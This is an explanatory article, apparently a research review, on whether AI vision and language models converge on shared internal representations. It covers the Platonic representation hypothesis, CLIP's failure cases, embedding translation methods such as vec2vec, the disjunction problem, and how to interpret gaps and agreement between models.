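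*un²CLIP* (2025), another attempt to improve CLIP, notes that the pairs were chosen to make the original model fail. Any model would score poorly on images selected this way, so these scores don't measure CLIP's vision in general. Other CLIP-type models weren't subject to this selection, so part of their advantage over the original may come from the choice of pairs rather than from better vision.

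### Four steps and their weak points

Tong and colleagues' study has four steps, and the other studies carry out some or all of them:

1. Find a gap, which may be a pair of inputs, a group or a feature.
2. Describe what the inputs have in common or how they differ.
3. Establish which model lacks the distinction.
4. Test whether that model's behaviour suffers.

A search can report differences that don't exist, as the standard crosscoder did, or real ones that are very rare. ImageNet's 1.4 million pictures form almost a trillion pairs, so even two models that agree almost everywhere would probably disagree sharply about some of them. The 150 pairs in MMVP don't show how often CLIP confuses pictures in ordinary use. Fixed thresholds can also mislead, because a cosine similarity of 0.95 may be unusual in one model and common in another.

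Descriptions are uncertain because a handful of examples usually have several things in common. One of Kondapaneni and colleagues' RDX grids shows nine pictures of young, bushy maples near rocks and water, seven of them silver maples. The difference between the models could concern the species, the shape of the trees or the setting. The researchers also asked a language model to describe the grid, but this doesn't settle which explanation is right. A better check is to test the description on new pictures. If the difference concerns silver maples, it should reappear with silver maples in a car park and disappear with other maples beside a stream.

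A gap also doesn't show which model is wrong. DINOv2 might separate two pictures because of a background detail that CLIP rightly ignores. To address this, Tong and colleagues had people look at the pairs and write questions with clear answers. Even then, a high cosine doesn't prove that CLIP has lost the distinction. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.95 are still about 18 degrees apart, and a later network might be able to use that difference.

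Kondapaneni and colleagues compared CLIP with a version trained further on photographs of plants and animals, and found a difference that disappeared for this reason. Only the original CLIP placed a group of maples in autumn colours close together. When they applied a linear transformation to match the further-trained model's vectors to CLIP's as closely as possible, the group no longer stood out. Both models could represent autumn colours, but the further-trained one gave them less weight. Jiralerspong and Bricken similarly point out that when a crosscoder finds a feature for party narratives exclusive to Qwen, this shows only that Llama has no single matching direction, and Llama may still represent those narratives in another way. Training a simple classifier to detect the distinction from each model's vectors would help show whether the information is missing or arranged differently.

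Finally, a real difference in representation may have no effect on performance. On the maples, a classifier using the further-trained model's vectors was right 79.6% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the original CLIP. For the pictures near rocks and water, the further-trained model got 8 of 9 right and CLIP got 4, but with so few pictures this difference could be due to chance. On two other grids that RDX had picked out, both classifiers did reasonably well. On crows and ravens, RDX found clear differences between the models, including a group of footprints that only CLIP placed together, yet accuracy was almost equal, at 79.0% for CLIP and 78.7% for the other model.

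Removing a difference between two models and measuring the effect is a stronger test than comparing their accuracies. Jalali and colleagues trained CLIP further on ImageNet, with a penalty for clustering pictures differently from DINOv2. A simple classifier using the resulting vectors reached 73.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 67.2% for standard CLIP and 79.0% for DINOv2. Some of the gain may come from the extra training on ImageNet rather than from removing the difference. A control that gave CLIP the same training without the penalty would separate the two effects.

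## The case for studying common structure and the case for studying differences

A search for differences can uncover a distinction that one model lacks, but researchers then need further tests to learn what it means and whether it matters. Phillip Isola and Alexei Efros disagree about whether looking for differences is the best use of researchers' effort. They know each other's work well, since Isola was a postdoctoral researcher with Efros at Berkeley, and Efros has advised three of the four people who proposed the Platonic hypothesis.

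### Why Isola looks for universals

"The endeavor of science is to find the universals," Isola told Quanta Magazine. He thinks disagreements between models explain less than convergence does, and he finds cases of convergence more compelling. He lists "representational universals" on his web page among the questions his group studies. In a 2025 profile from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, he said he wanted to know what animals, humans and AI systems have in common.

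Researchers have good reason to study the structure that models share. Two models can differ for many incidental reasons, such as their random starting weights or the order of their training examples, and explaining one such difference may reveal little about any other model. If models that differ in all these ways still share a structure, its cause must be something they have in common, possibly the world their data describes.

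Huh and colleagues propose three pressures that could produce a shared structure. Every task rules out some representations, so fewer are possible for a model that has to solve many tasks. If there is a single best representation, a larger model is more likely to reach it. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with size, which would keep large models from reaching complicated solutions that differ from model to model.

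Training on the same tasks isn't enough to make networks' representations agree, because two networks can solve every task equally well with different representations. The argument therefore also depends on networks tending to learn the same representation out of all those that work.

Huh and colleagues also show mathematically how a picture model and a text model could arrive at the same arrangement. They imagine a world of separate events, each with exactly one picture and one sentence. The models learn to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. In the ideal case, the inner product of a model's vectors for observations a and b equals, apart from a constant,

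$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where P(a,b) is the probability that two nearby observations are a and b. This quantity, called pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. Because every event has its own picture and its own sentence, the probabilities are the same for pictures as for sentences, and both models learn the same table of inner products.

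The result depends on this one-to-one match. Suppose 10% of observations show rain and 5% show rain umbrellas, which occur only near rain. The formula gives log(0.05/0.005), or 2.3, for rain and rain umbrellas. Another 5% of observations show beach umbrellas, which never occur near rain. If captions call both kinds "umbrella", the word accounts for 10% of observations, and the formula gives log(0.05/0.01), or 1.6, for "umbrella" and "rain". The picture model and the text model would learn different similarities even with perfect training.

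Huh and colleagues tested the theory on real data. They derived an arrangement of colours from how often colours occur together in pictures, and compared it with the arrangements in language models trained on text. Both roughly resembled the arrangement in human perception. Colours suit the theory unusually well, though, because the common ones have their own names.

### Translating between models without matched examples

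If models share a structure, tools and findings should carry over from one to another. Huh and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers joined the early layers of one vision model to the later layers of another through a simple learned connection, and the combined model still performed well. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes a related result for seven models that predict how atoms interact. Researchers mapped the models into one space using a set of reference atomic environments, and could then join parts of their representations.

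Such methods usually need some inputs that both models have processed. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed that requirement for text-embedding models. They conjecture that models with the same training objective and the same kind of data arrange their inputs so similarly that a translator can learn to convert one model's vectors into another's without matched pairs.

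Their method, vec2vec, sends both models' vectors through a shared hidden space and trains the translator to meet several requirements. A second network, trained to spot fakes, must be unable to tell converted vectors from the target model's real ones. Similarities between texts must survive the conversion. A vector converted to the other model and back must also match the original. This round-trip requirement is the central idea of CycleGAN, an image-translation method that Isola and Efros developed with two colleagues in 2017. Jha and colleagues tested dropping requirements on only one pair of models. There, removing either the round-trip or the similarity requirement cut the share of correct matches from 91% to about zero.

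The researchers trained each translator by giving the two models separate sets of a million passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and answers from Wikipedia. They then converted the vectors of new texts and checked whether each converted vector was closer to the correct target than to any other candidate.

| Test | Candidates | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| New passages from Natural Questions | 8,192 | 82% to 100% |
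| Tweets | 800 | 53% to 100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1% to 60% |
| Passages from Natural Questions, with CLIP as one of the models | 8,192 | 0% to 72% |

With 8,192 candidates, random guessing would be right about 0.01% of the time. The first three rows cover 14 translations between models built on different base networks. They leave out six translations between models built on BERT, because those models' vectors already matched 99% to 100% of the time on Natural Questions without any conversion.

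Jha and colleagues also report high cosines between the converted vectors and the correct ones, but these are less informative. For one pair of models, vec2vec and a simpler matching method both reached a cosine of 0.83, even though vec2vec found the correct match 84% of the time and the simpler method almost never did. The likely reason, according to Dar (2025) in *mini-vec2vec*, is that all of a model's vectors share a component that accounts for about 30% to 70% of their length. Even the vector of the wrong text is therefore similar to the correct one.

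Dar also showed that a much simpler conversion is enough. His method groups each model's vectors into 20 clusters, then matches the two sets by comparing how similar the clusters are to one another within each model. It uses the matched clusters as reference points to pair roughly similar texts, fits a Procrustes rotation to these pairs, and refines the rotation in repeated rounds. With 60,000 sentences, it found the correct match 96% to 100% of the time. It took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec needs one to seven days on a graphics processor. For one pair of models, the method sometimes reached a worse solution that found the correct match about 90% of the time.

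Dar's conversion is close to a pure rotation, so it can do little to create agreement by distorting one model's space to fit the other. The two models' vectors must already be arranged similarly, though far from identically. After Dar removed the common component, the average cosine between converted and correct vectors was only 0.49 to 0.71, or angles of roughly 45 to 61 degrees. This is enough to pick out one text among 8,192, because unrelated vectors would be close to 90 degrees apart.

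Translation also allows tools made for one model to work on another. Jha and colleagues translated vectors of company emails from one model's representation to another's, then used an existing method to turn them back into text. For some pairs of models, a language model judged that the recovered text revealed information about as many as 80% of the 50 emails. The text was often garbled, but it could include names, dates and financial details. A stolen database of vectors is therefore a privacy risk even if the thief doesn't have the model that produced them.

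These results support Isola's research aim more than they support the Platonic hypothesis. Both methods learn from texts drawn from a single source, and the clusters might not match if one model's texts came from Wikipedia and the other's from medical records. Jha and colleagues also had to select the best of several training runs because training is unstable. More importantly, neither study tests whether translation becomes easier as models become more capable, so the results show high alignment but not convergence. Both studies also compare only text with text, since even the test with CLIP used passages of text as inputs.

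### Why Efros looks for differences

Efros objected in Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions used for the 2024 result contained very similar information by design, whereas most data have features that are hard to translate. He pointed out that people go to art museums instead of just reading the catalogue. Huh and colleagues accept the general point. They doubt that language can fully describe watching a total solar eclipse, or that a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

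Koepke and colleagues compare vision and language models to animals with different senses. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll argued that each kind of animal lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*. A tick's world consists of differences in heat, and a bat's world consists of echoes. In Koepke and colleagues' view, vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the details in their own ways.

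The disagreement matters for how people build models. If every kind of data led to the same representation, developers could train on whichever kind was most convenient. Koepke and colleagues note that supporters of training on text alone have read the Platonic hypothesis this way. If the differences persist, a model trained only on text may never learn some of what it could have learned from pictures. In that case, studying the differences is the most direct way to find out what each kind of data contributes.

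Efros also argues that the choice of dataset can favour agreement. A collection of well-matched pictures and captions leaves out most of the material that is hard to translate between images and words. If the collection is also small, two models may pick the same neighbour for an item only because the collection contains nothing closer. Christopher Wolfram, who studies language models' representations at the University of Chicago, makes the broader point in Quanta Magazine that a result from one dataset may not hold for a more unusual one.

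In reply, one can defend matched pairs as a control. If a picture and its caption carried different information, low alignment might show only that the models had received different inputs. Matched pairs let researchers test whether two models arrange the same information similarly, and Koepke and colleagues wrote long picture descriptions for a similar reason. But high alignment on such pairs doesn't show that the models' representations would align on data that no caption describes well, so Efros's objection still applies to the wider claim.

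Huh and colleagues suggest that, in practice, it might not matter that shared information limits alignment. They point to CLIP, which does well on many purely visual tasks even though its training rewards it for capturing only what pictures and captions share. But CLIP confuses some pairs of pictures that DINOv2 separates, which suggests that the limit does matter for some tasks.

Koepke and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which one model describes a picture in words and another reconstructs the picture from the description. If details are missing from the reconstruction, the text may not have carried them, or either model may have performed poorly. The test would therefore be most convincing if the reconstruction were accurate.

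The two aims are compatible. Efros co-wrote a 2023 paper on "Rosetta Neurons", neurons in different vision models that respond to the same patterns, and Huh and colleagues cite it as evidence of common structure. Some searches for differences also depend on common structure, because they rotate models' representations into a shared space before comparing them. Fabian Gröger's calibration study found that models agree increasingly about close neighbours. In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), he stresses that they may still differ significantly in how they represent the world as a whole.

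### Similarity and what a representation is about

Isola and Efros both treat similar arrangements as evidence about how models represent the world. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) question that inference. Engineers call any internal encoding of an input a representation. Philosophers usually also require that a representation is about something and can be wrong about it.

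The difficulty comes from an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called it the disjunction problem. Suppose a certain brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and occasionally when the person sees a horse in bad light. If the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about "dogs, or horses in bad light", and the person who sees the horse hasn't made a mistake. To say the person has mistaken the horse for a dog, we need some other reason to say the state is about dogs.

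Alignment scores have the same problem, because they depend only on which inputs produce which vectors. If every cow in a photo collection stands on grass and no other picture contains grass, a model that responds only to cows and one that responds only to grass will arrange the pictures identically. Every measure will then give them a perfect score. Photographs of cows on a beach would expose the difference. But two models that both respond to grass would still agree on those photographs, and a researcher who looks only at the score may conclude that both recognise cows.

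Landau and Keren favour theories in which a representation's content depends on its function. Roughly, a state is about dogs if the system uses it to deal successfully with dogs. Some versions require the function to have evolved, which would rule out AI models, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea allows the function to come from learning and feedback. On his account, researchers would need to find out which parts of a network use a representation and how the representation contributes to success or failure at a task.

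This is a strong objection to the claim that models are recovering the structure of reality. It is a much weaker objection to the more modest claim that they are converging on a shared statistical model of their data, which Landau and Keren acknowledge is a possible reading of the hypothesis. Embedding translation also works regardless of what the vectors are about. Landau and Keren suggest that the chance inflation found by Gröger and colleagues is a practical consequence of the disjunction problem, but the two problems are separate, because the cow model and the grass model would still score perfectly after calibration removed agreement due to chance.

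### What a gap can mean

Models' representations of an input may align poorly for several reasons, and each reason has different implications for what the models can't do. The grouping of these reasons below is based on an analysis of the evidence, not a published taxonomy.

Hoverflies are harmless flies that look like wasps. Suppose that vision model A groups photographs of them with flies, and vision model B groups them with wasps.

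| Explanation | Observation that would favour it | What it implies about limitations |
|---|---|---|
| Model B lacks the distinction | Classifiers can separate hoverflies from wasps in new photographs using A's vectors but not B's | B, and systems that rely on its vectors, will confuse them |
| The photographs are ambiguous | Experts disagree about the same photographs, and the gap closes with clearer ones | The photographs are the limit, though a model may still be overconfident about them |
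| The models hold different valid information | Classifiers succeed with either model's vectors, and each model is better at a different task | Neither model is deficient overall, and combining them may help |
| Training is incomplete | The gap shrinks with further training or more photographs of hoverflies | The limitation is real but probably temporary |
| The measurement is noisy | The gap disappears with other comparison photographs or another reasonable measure | The gap is no evidence of a limitation |

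Checking for noise first makes sense because it requires no new training. Comparing two copies of model A trained from different random starts is also useful. If the copies differ on hoverflies as much as A and B do, the difference between A and B may come from chance variation in training rather than anything distinctive about B.

A simple classifier can fail even when the information is present, if only a more complex one could use it. Several explanations can also be true at once, for example if B has seen few hoverflies and the test photographs are blurred.

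The results for medical records show how hard it can be to choose between explanations. When Jha and colleagues converted vectors from a model called Granite to one called GTE, the average cosine with the correct vector was 0.87 for passages from Natural Questions and 0.85 for medical records, but correct matches fell from 95% to 8%. The two models may arrange medical texts differently. Alternatively, the translator's training text from Wikipedia may have included too little medical language, or the records may be so alike that a small error leads to the wrong one. The correct record's average rank was 346 out of 8,192, so the converted vectors usually ended up in roughly the right area. Training a translator on medical texts would test the second explanation, and checking whether the wrongly chosen records closely resemble the correct ones would test the third. Without these tests, the fall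 to 8% is weak evidence that the two models arrange medical texts differently.

### What agreement can mean

High alignment may reflect a shared understanding of the world. This explanation gains support if the models learned from separate datasets, and more if those datasets contain different kinds of data. The models' vectors should also change in similar ways when researchers alter only the relevant feature of an input, and the models should use that feature to answer correctly. Such results would make a shared limitation a less likely explanation of the alignment for the inputs tested. Huh and colleagues predict that if models are converging on an accurate picture of reality, larger models should make fewer false statements, provided that their training data are varied enough. A drop in false statements would fit this prediction, but better training methods could also cause it.

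Models may also agree because they share training data or started from the same trained network. The text-embedding models built on BERT are a likely example, since their vectors match without any translation and they may have had the same starting network. This explanation would gain support if agreement fell when researchers trained the models on separate data from separate starting points, or if the models shared mistakes found in a common source. Models with common training may still represent the world accurately, because shared data can teach them true things as well as false ones. But they probably share some weaknesses, which makes one model a poor check on another.

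Finally, models may agree because they all leave out the same thing. For example, a test set might contain four pictures: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. If two models represent only colour, their linear CKA is 1. If one of them learns to represent shape as well, and gives it equal weight, CKA falls to 0.71, even though that model has improved. When the other model learns shape too, CKA returns to 1, the same score as when neither model represented shape.

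Researchers need a reference from outside the pool to detect a shared omission, such as human judgments, a physical measurement or a model trained on another kind of data. If the reference includes a distinction that classifiers can't recover from any of the pool's vectors, all the models in the pool probably omit it. Adding even one model that represents the distinction would make the omission appear as a difference between models, so a pool that includes models with unusual training data can reveal more than a larger pool of similar models.
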